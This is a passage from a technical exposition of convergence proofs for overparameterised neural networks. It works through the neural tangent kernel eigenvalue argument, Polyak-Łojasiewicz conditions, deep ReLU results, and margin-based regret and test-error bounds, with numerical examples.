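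Raw data can contain parallel inputs, such as the same image at two brightness levels. Appending a constant coordinate to each input before rescaling it to length 1 ensures that no two distinct inputs are parallel. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) does this and derives a lower bound on $\lambda_0$ for inputs separated by at least a minimum distance.

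Such bounds matter because a positive $\lambda_0$ can still be tiny. For two inputs at a small angle $\varphi$, $\lambda_0$ is about $\varphi/2\pi$. At one degree it is 0.0029, so the linearised model takes more than a hundred times as long to fit opposite labels as at 60 degrees. For $n$ random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) proves that the smallest eigenvalue of a wide enough two-layer network lies between $n^{-4/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. In three dimensions these bounds are $n^{-2}$ and $n^{-1}$. In 101 dimensions the exponents are $-0.04$ and $-0.02$, so the eigenvalue hardly falls as the data set grows.

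### The kernel at initialisation is close to its limit

Each entry of $K(0)$ is an average over $m$ independent units. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $n^2$ entries lie within order $\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)/m}$ of their limits. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, and the norm of $K(0)-K^\infty$ is at most $n$ times this entrywise bound. The norm is useful here because adding a symmetric matrix of norm $\varepsilon$ to another symmetric matrix moves no eigenvalue by more than $\varepsilon$.

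A width of order $n^2 \log(n/\delta)/\lambda_0^2$ therefore keeps the difference below $\lambda_0/4$, so the smallest eigenvalue of $K(0)$ is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$. This is a mild requirement. In the two-point example, a network of width 10,000 has 5,000 independent pairs of units. The diagonal entries of $K(0)$ then typically differ from $1/2$ by about 0.007, and the off-diagonal entry differs from $1/6$ by about 0.003, while $\lambda_0/4$ is 0.083.

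### Small movements flip few units

Now suppose that every weight vector stays within a distance $R$ of its starting point. Since $x_i$ has length 1, the inner product $w_r \cdot x_i$ changes by at most $R$. Unit $r$ can switch for input $x_i$ only if

$$|w_r(0) \cdot x_i| \le R.$$

The initial inner product is a standard Gaussian, whose density is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the probability that it starts within $R$ of the threshold is at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.8R$.

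A kernel entry $K_{ij}$ changes only through units that switch for $x_i$ or $x_j$. Its expected change is therefore at most $4R/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the expected total over all entries is at most $n^2$ times that. Markov's inequality turns an expectation into a guarantee: a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

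$$\|K - K(0)\| \le \frac{4n^2R}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\delta}.$$

Choosing $R$ as a small constant times $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$ keeps this below $\lambda_0/4$, and the smallest eigenvalue remains above $\lambda_0/2$.

The trained weights depend on the initial ones, so we cannot treat the two as independent when computing probabilities. The argument therefore counts the units that *could* switch under some movement of length $R$. This count depends only on the initial weights, and the resulting bound holds for all nearby weights, including those that training reaches.

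### A positive eigenvalue limits the movement

The next step runs in the other direction. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of $K(s)$ is at least $\lambda_0/2$ at every time $s$ up to $t$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-u\|^2 = -2\,(y-u)^\top K(t)\,(y-u) \le -\lambda_0\,\|y-u\|^2,$$

and so $\|y-u(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|y-u(0)\|^2$. The kernel may move during this time, as long as it keeps the eigenvalue bound.

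A small residual also means slow weights. Under gradient flow,

$$\Big\|\frac{dw_r}{dt}\Big\| = \Big\|\frac{a_r}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-u_i)\,\mathbf{1}[w_r \cdot x_i \ge 0]\,x_i\Big\| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n |y_i-u_i| \le \frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt m}\,\|y-u\|.$$

The length of the residual decays at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 s/2}$, whose integral over all time is $2/\lambda_0$. No neuron can therefore travel farther than

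$$R' = \frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

Du and colleagues omit the factor 2 from this bound because they integrate $e^{-\lambda_0 s}$, which has the wrong exponent. Their appendix uses the right exponent for the case where both layers are trained. The error changes the required width by at most a constant factor.

In the two-point example, $\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\| = \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$. If the residual decays as $e^{-t/3}$, as it does with the limit kernel, each neuron moves at most $6/\sqrt m$. In the linearised model, a third of the units are off for both inputs and do not move, and the rest move exactly $3/\sqrt m$. The root-mean-square distance is therefore $\sqrt6/\sqrt m$, or about $2.4/\sqrt m$. The bound is twice the largest true distance because it adds the pulls of the two examples as if they pointed the same way. For a unit that is on for both inputs, the pulls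 are at an angle of 120 degrees and partly cancel.

At a width of 10,000 the bound is 0.06, and at most about 5% of the units start close enough to the threshold to switch for a given input.

### Closing the loop

The last two steps depend on each other. One shows that the eigenvalue stays large if the weights stay close, and the other shows that the weights stay close if the eigenvalue stays large. Zhao (2026) warns in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that this logic is "circular unless handled carefully".

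The careful version is a proof by contradiction. Assume that the width is large enough to make $R' < R$, and suppose that some neuron eventually reaches distance $R$ from its start. Let $t_0$ be the first time this happens. Up to $t_0$ every neuron is within $R$, so few units have switched and the eigenvalue has been at least $\lambda_0/2$. This implies that no neuron has moved farther than $R'$ by time $t_0$, contradicting the assumption that one has reached $R$. So every neuron stays within $R$ of its start throughout training.

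The argument is not circular because each step depends only on what happened earlier. A neuron can escape only after the eigenvalue has dropped, and the eigenvalue can drop only after a neuron has escaped, so neither can happen first. The argument also requires the weights to move continuously, which they do under gradient flow even though the gradient of a ReLU network can jump. A neuron therefore cannot get from inside $R'$ to outside $R$ without passing through the distances in between.

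In the example, the proof can assume only a smallest eigenvalue of $\lambda_0/2 = 1/6$, so the movement bound doubles to $R' = 12/\sqrt m$. Each entry of the $2 \times 2$ kernel can then change by at most about $0.8R'$, and the matrix by at most $1.6R'$, or about $19/\sqrt m$. For this to stay below $\lambda_0/4 = 1/12$, the width must be at least about 53,000. A width of 10,000 does not meet this condition, so the proof guarantees nothing about a network of that size, even though the flip count seemed small enough.

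### The theorem

In general, the condition $R' < R$ reads

$$\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0} < c\,\frac{\delta\lambda_0}{n^2},$$

with a small constant $c$. It holds if $m$ is at least of order $n^5\|y-u(0)\|^2/(\lambda_0^4\delta^2)$. The initial outputs and the labels are both of order 1, so the squared residual has a mean of order $n$, and Markov's inequality bounds it by order $n/\delta$. Du and colleagues arrive at the following theorem.

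Suppose that all inputs have length 1, that no two are parallel, and that the labels are bounded by a constant. If the width is at least of order

$$\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the initial weights, gradient flow satisfies, at all times,

$$\|y-u(t)\|^2 \le e^{-\lambda_0 t}\,\|y-u(0)\|^2.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the factor $n^6$ in this width is already $10^{18}$. For the two-point example with $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 5.2 million times an unspecified constant, while the direct calculation needed only about 53,000. Most of the excess comes from crude steps. Adding up the changes of all $n^2$ kernel entries contributes a factor of $n^4$, because the width depends on the square of $R'/R$. Each use of Markov's inequality also adds powers of $1/\delta$. Du and colleagues deliberately used the simplest tools and expected better ones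 to reduce the width, which later work has confirmed.

The rate does not depend on the width, but it is half the linearised model's rate, because the proof allows for the eigenvalue falling to $\lambda_0/2$. In the example, the theorem guarantees a squared residual of at most $2e^{-t/3}$, while the limit kernel gives $2e^{-2t/3}$.

The theorem bounds the network's loss and does not mention the linearised model. A bound on the gap between the two takes one more line. Let $u^{\mathrm{lin}}$ be the outputs of the linearised model, started at the same weights, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest value of $\|K(t)-K(0)\|$ during training. Subtracting the two residual equations gives

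$$\frac{d}{dt}(u-u^{\mathrm{lin}}) = -K(0)\,(u-u^{\mathrm{lin}}) + \big(K(t)-K(0)\big)(y-u).$$

The gap starts at zero, the last term feeds it, and the term before it shrinks it at a rate of at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$. The result is

$$\|u(t)-u^{\mathrm{lin}}(t)\| \le \frac{4\,\varepsilon}{3\lambda_0}\,\|y-u(0)\|.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the movement bound, both $\varepsilon$ and the gap fall as $1/\sqrt m$. This is a full coupling, but only for the outputs on the training data.

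### Finite steps, and training both layers

Gradient descent replaces continuity with induction. The claim to carry from one step to the next is

$$\|y-u(k)\|^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Big)^k\,\|y-u(0)\|^2,$$

where $k$ counts steps and $\eta$ is the step size. If it holds up to step $k$, a geometric series bounds the distance that any neuron has moved after the next step by $4\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$, twice the bound for gradient flow.

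A unit may now cross its threshold in the middle of a step, so the change in output is no longer exactly the step times the gradient. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the units that cannot switch within distance $R$ from the few that can. The units that cannot switch respond linearly and produce the decrease in the residual. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error from the other units is at most proportional to their number. As in ordinary gradient descent, there is also an overshoot term of at most $\eta^2n^2\|y-u(k)\|^2$. With a step size of order $\lambda_0/n^2$ and a small enough $R$, these errors cancel at most half of the decrease, and the induction holds. The required width is of the same order as before. Reaching a loss of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps.

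When both layers train under gradient flow, the kernel gains a second part from the output weights. This part is positive semi-definite, so it can only speed up the decay, and the proof drops it. But the output weights also multiply the hidden-layer part of the kernel, so the proof must show that they stay close to $\pm1$. Their speed depends on the largest initial value of $w_r \cdot x_i$ among all $m$ units, which grows slowly with $m$, so the width requirement gains a factor of $\log(m/\delta)$.

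### The labels hardly matter

The labels enter the proof only through the length of the initial residual, so random labels of the same size get the same guarantee as true ones. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels. The theorem therefore concerns only training loss. A network that has memorised noise satisfies it as well as one that has learned something useful, so conclusions about new inputs require further assumptions.

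Du and colleagues drew 1,000 points from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, gave them random Gaussian labels, and ran 100 epochs of gradient descent at several widths. In wider networks the loss fell faster, a smaller share of the on/off patterns changed, and the neuron that moved farthest moved less. These trends match the proof, but the experiment does not test the width requirement, which for 1,000 points is far too large for any computer to handle.

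Ignoring the labels also loses information about speed. If both labels in the two-point example are $+1$, the residual lies along $(1,1)$, and the linearised model fits it at rate $2/3$ instead of $1/3$. The theorem gives both cases the same bound because it uses only the smallest eigenvalue. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) use the same kernel to follow the residual more closely. They use this analysis to explain why random labels take longer to fit than true ones, and to bound the test error.

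### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Little in this proof is specific to ReLU units. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, extract the general form. They use a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which a loss $L$ satisfies on a set of weights $S$, with a constant $\mu > 0$, if

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,L(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } S.$$

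Wherever the loss is positive the gradient is nonzero, so gradient descent cannot stall inside $S$ above zero loss. For the squared loss,

$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla L\|^2 = \tfrac12\,(y-u)^\top K\,(y-u) \ge \lambda_{\min}(K)\,L,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at those weights. A kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is at least $\mu$ throughout $S$ therefore gives the condition. If the eigenvalue is zero at some point of $S$, the condition fails there for some choice of labels.

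Liu and colleagues argue that this condition suits overparameterised models better than convexity does. For example, if a model $f = aw$ has two weights and is trained on a single label of 1, the weights that fit the label form the curve $aw = 1$. The points $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$ both lie on this curve, but their midpoint gives an output of 1.125. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, and no piece of this curve is convex, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of any solution. But the tangent kernel is the single number $a^2+w^2$, which is at least 2 everywhere on the curve. A two-layer ReLU network with only its hidden weights trained is a partial exception, because its loss is convex as long as no unit switches on or off.

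In the same small model, the condition can hold only locally. At $a = w = 0$ the gradient vanishes although the loss is $\tfrac12$, so no positive $\mu$ works for all weights. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, prove that two-layer linear networks in general have no such $\mu$, and no finite bound on the curvature of the loss that holds everywhere. They instead bound $\mu$ and the curvature along the path of gradient descent, and obtain exponential convergence at finite width without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values.

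For a local condition to be useful, it has to hold as far as training reaches. Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed $\|\nabla L\|$ while the loss falls at rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$. Combined with the condition, this limits the whole path to a length of

$$\frac{\|y-u(0)\|}{\sqrt\mu}.$$

In the two-point example with $\mu = 1/3$, this is $\sqrt6$, which is exactly the total distance that the linearised model's weights travel across all units. This total is the same at every width, and a wider network divides it among more units. For finite steps, Liu and colleagues assume that the condition holds on a ball of radius $2G\,\|y-u(0)\|/\mu$ around the start, where $G$ bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights. They prove that the ball then contains a global minimum and that gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to one exponentially fast. The result does not depend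 on the loss outside the ball.

The remaining step is to show that wide networks satisfy the condition on such a ball. For smooth activations, the proof bounds the second derivatives of the outputs instead of counting the units that switch. If these derivatives are small, the tangent features change slowly, and the kernel keeps most of its smallest eigenvalue across the ball. In a network with $D$ hidden layers and a linear output, the second derivatives are at most of order $R^{3D}/\sqrt m$ within distance $R$ of a random start, up to logarithmic factors. The sufficient width therefore grows as $n/\mu^{6D+2}$, times a factor that depends on how much of the eigenvalue the kernel may lose. With ten hidden layers the exponent on $1/\mu$ is 62, so the theorem establishes that a sufficient width exists but gives no practical estimate of it. The theorem also excludes ReLU, although Liu and colleagues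 expect it to extend to that case.

Their framework shows, as the proof of Du and colleagues does not, that a network can converge quickly without following its linearisation. Suppose that a wide network's output passes through a smooth increasing function whose slope is always at least $\rho > 0$. The tangent kernel is then multiplied by slopes that change as the outputs change, so it does not stay nearly constant, however wide the network is. Its smallest eigenvalue still remains above $\rho^2$ times that of the original network, and training still converges exponentially.

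Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, apply the same idea at ordinary widths. They prove the condition on a region around the starting weights where the kernel changes slowly enough, but they assume that gradient descent stays inside this region, a step that Du and colleagues proved. Their experiments show that the assumption can fail. On a two-class version of MNIST, a network of width 1,024 left the region at a step size of 0.001, and its weights drifted by 1.870. At half that step size, the drift was 0.158 and the kernel stayed well conditioned.

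### Deep ReLU networks

In a network with many ReLU layers, a unit that switches in one layer changes the inputs to the next, which may switch more units there, and a naive estimate of the error grows exponentially with depth. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, show that the estimate need not grow this fast. They train the hidden layers of a network of depth $D$ on inputs that are at least a distance $s$ apart. If the width exceeds some polynomial in $n$, $D$ and $1/s$, then with high probability gradient descent reaches a squared loss of $\epsilon$ in a number of steps given by another polynomial in these quantities times $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

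Allen-Zhu and colleagues begin with the random network. Each ReLU layer removes about half of a signal's squared length, and the variance of the initial weights compensates by doubling it, so signals keep roughly the same length through all layers. Inputs that start a distance $s$ apart stay at least a constant fraction of $s$ apart. Next, they allow arbitrary changes to every weight matrix, each of norm at most a small $\omega$. They prove that at most a fraction of order $\omega^{2/3}D$ of the units in any layer switch, and that the signals barely change. This bound on switches is the deep-network counterpart of counting the units that could switch within distance $R$.

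From this they derive a lower bound on the gradient. The main obstacle is that the contributions of different examples could cancel. The separation between inputs prevents this, because even when one example's contribution is fixed, the others remain random enough not to offset it. For a network with a single output, the squared gradient norm is at least of order $sm/n^2$ times the loss, which is again the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. The factor $m$ comes from their scaling of the weights, and a step size of order $1/m$ compensates for it.

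A large gradient does not guarantee that a finite step reduces the loss. The usual proof that it does requires a bounded second derivative, which ReLU networks lack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker property that they call semi-smoothness. For weights $W$ near the start and a small change $W'$,

$$L(W+W') \le L(W) + \langle \nabla L(W), W' \rangle + c_1\,\|W'\|\sqrt{L(W)} + c_2\,\|W'\|^2.$$

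An ordinary smooth function satisfies this inequality without the $c_1$ term, which allows for units that switch during the step. This term shrinks only in proportion to the step, as does the first-order decrease in loss, so a smaller step doesn't make it negligible by comparison. It is harmless because it contains the square root of the loss, so it shrinks as training succeeds, and because its effect becomes smaller relative to the $c_2$ term as the width grows.

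The same estimates show that the deep network stays close to its linearisation. Gradient descent changes each weight matrix by a norm $\omega$ of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the relative change in the tangent kernel is at most of order $\omega^{1/3}$, or $m^{-1/6}$. This guarantee is much weaker than the $1/\sqrt m$ for two layers, because reducing the bound by a factor of ten requires a million times the width. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply in practice, and they attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of switching units.

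They also examined VGG19, a practical 19-layer image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10. At six points between epochs 5 and 160, they plotted the loss around the current weights along the gradient and along the direction of most negative curvature. The gradient remained large enough, and following it downhill reduced the loss, although practical training often moves the weights farther than the theory allows. The plots are consistent with the example of the nonlinear output layer, where the gradient bound holds even though the kernel does not stay fixed, but a two-dimensional slice cannot establish the inequality in millions of dimensions.

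## Proving convergence through convexity: classification and test error

The squared-loss proof relies on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, which is tiny when two inputs are nearly identical, even if they share a label and are easy to fit. Classification allows a proof that doesn't use this eigenvalue. The proof compares gradient descent with a fixed set of weights that classifies the data well, and uses convexity to show that gradient descent does nearly as well as those weights.

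### Gradients with a frozen pattern

Li and Liang were the first to move away from proofs based on the eigenvalue. They assume the data fall into $k$ classes, each made up of $l$ clusters. Each cluster is at most $s/8l$ wide, and clusters from different classes are at least $s$ apart, but clusters of the same class may lie close together. They train the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network on the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes.

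For each hidden unit, the gradient of this loss is a sum over the examples that turn the unit on, weighted by the current prediction errors. Li and Liang define a pseudo-gradient that keeps the current errors but uses the on/off pattern of the initial weights, so it equals the true gradient for any unit whose pattern has not changed.

They sketch the proof for the case where each cluster is a single point. In the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, a step of size $\eta$ moves one weight vector by at most about $\eta/\sqrt m$. The argument used to count switches in the squared-loss proof then bounds the share of units that may have switched for any of the $kl$ points after $t$ steps by a quantity of order $kl\,\eta t/\sqrt m$.

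The proof also needs the pseudo-gradient to be large whenever the error is large, which could fail if the contributions of different examples cancel. Suppose that the network still misclassifies a point $x_1$. The inner product of a unit's initial weight vector with its pseudo-gradient is a weighted sum of ReLU functions, one for each point. As the weight vector varies along the direction of $x_1$, this sum has a kink where the unit switches on or off for $x_1$. For a reasonable fraction of the units, no point from another class causes a switch near this kink, so those points contribute only a linear term there. Points of the same class may cause switches nearby, but these bend the sum in the same direction. The linear term cannot cancel the kink, so the sum cannot stay near zero, and at least a fraction of order $s/(kl)$ of the units has a large pseudo-gradient.

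To combine the two parts, we treat $k$, $l$ and $s$ as constants and ignore logarithms. While the error is above $\epsilon$, a constant share of the units has a gradient of at least order $\epsilon/\sqrt m$, so the squared length of the whole gradient is at least of order $\epsilon^2$. Each step then lowers the loss by order $\eta\epsilon^2$, and about $1/(\eta\epsilon^2)$ steps are enough. By then, at most a share of order $1/(\epsilon^2\sqrt m)$ of the units has switched. Li and Liang keep this share below order $\epsilon$, which gives a width of order $1/\epsilon^6$.

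The full theorem covers clusters of positive width and SGD on fresh examples, and it bounds the test error. The required network width and number of examples are polynomial in $k$, $l$, $1/s$ and $1/\epsilon$, and do not depend on the input dimension. In an experiment on synthetic data with ten classes of two clusters each, fewer than 10% of the on/off values changed during training, and the weights moved less than a tenth of their initial length. The results on MNIST were similar but less clear.

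### A regret bound

Li and Liang still had to bound the gradient from below. A more direct use of convexity makes that step unnecessary. Let $L(W)$ be the average of the logistic losses $\ell(y_i f_i(W))$, where $f_i(W)$ is the network's output on example $i$. Suppose that on some ball around the initial weights $W_0$ the network is nearly linear, meaning that for any $W$ and $W'$ in the ball,

$$\big|f_i(W') - f_i(W) - \nabla f_i(W)\cdot(W'-W)\big| \le \kappa.$$

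Let $W^*$ be any fixed point in the ball. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, so

$$\ell(y_i f_i(W^*)) \ge \ell(y_i f_i(W_t)) + \ell'(y_i f_i(W_t))\, y_i\,\big(f_i(W^*) - f_i(W_t)\big).$$

Near-linearity allows us to replace the difference of outputs by $\nabla f_i(W_t)\cdot(W^*-W_t)$, at a cost of at most $\kappa$, because the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1. Averaging over the examples gives

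$$L(W_t) - L(W^*) \le \nabla L(W_t)\cdot(W_t - W^*) + \kappa.$$

The inner product also appears in the squared distance to $W^*$ after one step of gradient descent:

$$\|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2 = \|W_t-W^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,\nabla L(W_t)\cdot(W_t-W^*) + \eta^2\|\nabla L(W_t)\|^2.$$

If the network does much worse than $W^*$, the inner product is large and the step brings the weights closer to $W^*$. This cannot go on for long, because the distance cannot fall below zero. To make this precise, solve for the inner product, insert it into the previous inequality and sum over $T$ steps. The distances cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last. If the gradient has length at most 1, as it does for the two-layer network in the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the result is

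$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T} L(W_t) \le L(W^*) + \frac{\|W_0-W^*\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{2} + \kappa.$$

In online learning, the regret is the total loss of the steps taken minus the total loss of a fixed alternative. If $B$ is the distance from $W_0$ to $W^*$, then with a step size of $B/\sqrt T$, the average regret over $T$ steps is at most $B/\sqrt T + \kappa$. For $B = 10$, the first term is 0.1 after 10,000 steps.

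Gradient descent does not use $W^*$, so the bound holds for every comparison point in the ball, including the best one. The loss may also change from step to step, as it does in SGD. A convergence proof then needs a $W^*$ with low loss close to the initialization, and an argument that the weights stay in the ball for $T$ steps. The theorems below differ in how $W^*$ is found.

### Learning a smaller network

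*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) constructs $W^*$ from a small target network with $p$ hidden units and smooth activations, such as sines, exponentials or low-degree polynomials. The learner is a much wider two-layer ReLU network, and only its hidden weights are trained. The inputs have length 1 but may otherwise follow any distribution, and the target need not fit the labels perfectly.

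The construction treats the on/off values of the random units as building blocks. For a smooth activation $\phi$ and a unit vector $u$, there is a bounded function $h$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,b}\big[\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x + b \ge 0]\; h(w\cdot u,\, b)\big] \approx \phi(u\cdot x),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are a random weight vector and bias. Averaged over many random units, the weighted on/off values reproduce the target unit. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang change each hidden weight vector by a small amount proportional to $h$, so that the pseudo-network's output approximates this average. Repeating the construction for all $p$ target units gives $W^*$.

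The proof then applies the convexity argument to the pseudo-network, which is linear in its weights. The gradients come from the real network, so the coupling must bound the differences between the two networks' gradients and between their outputs. For a network with one output, the distance $B$ is of order $pC$, where $C$ measures the complexity of the activation through its power series. The regret bound suggests about $(pC/\epsilon)^2$ steps, which matches the theorem up to logarithms. The average expected loss on new data is then within $\epsilon$ of the best target's. The width must be polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and a related measure of complexity, but increasing it further barely changes the number of examples needed.

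The theorem is of little use for targets that use ReLU, because the known smooth approximations to ReLU have a complexity exponential in $1/\epsilon$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also study learners and targets with three layers. The changes in the two hidden layers interact, so the analysis uses a second-order approximation instead of a linear one. The loss is no longer nearly convex, and their proof shows that noisy SGD escapes from saddle points.

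### A margin in the tangent features

The required width can be much smaller if the tangent features separate the classes, as Ji and Telgarsky (2019) show in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. They study the two-layer ReLU network with trained hidden weights. Their assumption involves a function $v$ that assigns a direction of movement $v(w)$, of length at most 1, to every possible initial weight vector $w$. For some such $v$ and some $\gamma > 0$, every example must satisfy

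$$y_i\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\,v(w)\cdot x_i\;\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x_i > 0]\,\big] \ge \gamma.$$

The number $\gamma$ is a margin. If each unit moves a distance $B/\sqrt m$ along $a_r v(w_r)$, the total distance is at most $B$, and in a wide network the linearised output on every example moves towards the correct sign by at least about $B\gamma$. The resulting weights are the comparison point.

Unlike the smallest eigenvalue, the margin depends on the labels. For the two inputs 60 degrees apart with opposite labels, the largest possible $\gamma$ is $1/3$. At one degree apart, it falls to 0.007. If the inputs one degree apart have the same label instead, it is almost exactly $1/2$.

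Ji and Telgarsky improve on the general regret bound in two ways. Doubling the hidden weights of a ReLU network doubles its output, so $f_i(W) = \nabla f_i(W)\cdot W$ exactly. This removes $\kappa$ from the inequality, provided the proof evaluates $W^*$ with the on/off pattern of the current step. Write $L^{(t)}(W^*)$ for the resulting loss. In addition, the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than the loss itself. The squared gradient is therefore at most $L(W_t)$, and the left-hand side can absorb it. For step sizes up to 1,

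$$\eta L(W_t) \le \|W_t-W^*\|^2 - \|W_{t+1}-W^*\|^2 + 2\eta L^{(t)}(W^*).$$

If $L^{(t)}(W^*)$ stays below $\epsilon/4$, the average training loss falls to $\epsilon$ after $2B^2/(\eta\epsilon)$ steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

### Stopping before the weights leave the ball

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training to ever lower loss pushes the outputs, and with them the weights, towards infinity. No ball contains the whole path, and the proof has to stop training at some point. But the necessary distance grows slowly. The loss at a correct output of size $z$ is about $e^{-z}$, so a loss of 0.01 requires an output of 4.6 and a loss of 0.0001 only 9.2. The distance that Ji and Telgarsky need is

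$$B = \frac{4}{\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{2\ln(4n/\delta)} + \ln(4/\epsilon)\Big),$$

where $\delta$ controls the failure probability. The square root covers the random initial output, and half of the movement's effect is a reserve against units that switch.

A comparison point at this distance is not enough, because the path of gradient descent might be much longer. Multiplying the number of steps by the largest possible step gives a bound that grows as $1/\epsilon$. Ji and Telgarsky avoid this by measuring progress in the direction from $W_0$ to $W^*$. Let $q_t$ be the average steepness of the loss over the examples at step $t$. One step moves each neuron by at most $\eta q_t/\sqrt m$, and because of the margin it also moves the weights as a whole by at least $\tfrac34\gamma\eta q_t$ in the direction of $W^*$. The inequality above keeps the weights within $\sqrt2\,B$ of $W^*$, so they can travel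 at most $(1+\sqrt2)B$ in that direction. The sum of all $\eta q_t$ is therefore at most $4B/\gamma$, and no neuron moves farther than

$$\frac{4B}{\gamma\sqrt m}.$$

If the network is wide, few units switch within this distance, so $W^*$ keeps its margin and low loss. As in the squared-loss proof, assuming that some step breaks the bound leads to a contradiction at the first such step, so the bound holds at every step.

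The theorem holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$ for widths of at least $4096B^2/\gamma^6$. Since $B$ itself contains $1/\gamma$, this is of order $1/\gamma^8$, multiplied by logarithms of $n$, $1/\delta$ and $1/\epsilon$. For two inputs 60 degrees apart with opposite labels, a target loss of 0.1 and a success probability of 90%, the formula gives 21 billion units. Lowering the target to 0.01 raises this to 37 billion. With two million examples and the same margin, the original target would need 42 billion. The width therefore grows very slowly with the number of examples and as the target loss shrinks, but the constant is enormous. For the same two inputs, the direct calculation with the squared loss needed about 53,000 units.

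### What the margin hides

The width has no polynomial dependence on $n$ only if the margin $\gamma$ stays fixed as the data set grows. Ji and Telgarsky prove that with random labels, $\gamma$ is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9. For 1,000 examples, the factor $1/\gamma^8$ is then at least $1.6\times10^{17}$, so the theorem is no more practical for fitting random labels than the squared-loss theorem. If no two inputs are parallel, the margin is always positive, but their general lower bound on it shrinks as $1/n^3$. With a margin that small, the sufficient width grows as $n^{24}$.

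The margin can be much larger when the labels have a simple relation to the inputs. Ji and Telgarsky examine the noisy 2-XOR distribution, which consists of $2^d$ points in $d$ dimensions. Exactly one of the first two coordinates is nonzero, and the label is $+1$ if it is the first and $-1$ if it is the second. The other coordinates are random signs, scaled so that each point has length 1. No linear classifier can separate these classes, but the tangent features can, with a margin $\gamma$ of at least $1/(60d)$. A data set may contain as many as $2^d$ distinct points, so $1/\gamma$ can be as small as order $\log n$. The required width is still impractical. At $d = 20$ there are about a million points, and the guaranteed margin gives a factor $1/\gamma^8$ above $10^{24}$.

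Some polynomial dependence on the margin is unavoidable for this type of proof. On the same distribution, Ji and Telgarsky take four points that differ only in the first two coordinates. If the width is at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$, with probability one half no change to the weights lets the linearised model separate these points. Gradient descent might still succeed at such widths, but proving this would require tracking how the features change during training.

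The assumption also presupposes much of what a theory of learning should explain. A positive margin means that the random initial features can already classify every example correctly, and the theorem shows that gradient descent finds a classifier that does so. The test-error results require a positive margin on almost every possible input, which excludes mislabeled data. The theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang allows such data but requires a width polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.

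### From regret to test error

If SGD uses each example only once, a bound on regret is easy to turn into a bound on test error. The weights at step $t$ depend only on earlier examples, so their error on the next example is an unbiased estimate of their test error. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) applies this to ReLU networks of depth $D$ with all layers trained. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average test error of the weights over $n$ steps is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ higher than the fraction of steps at which the network misclassifies the next example. For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this difference is about 0.024.

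The regret bound controls the mistakes themselves, because each one costs a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2$. In units where the gradient of each layer has length of order 1, Cao and Gu obtain

$$\text{test error} \le \min_{f}\, \frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i f(x_i)) + O\Big(\frac{DB}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

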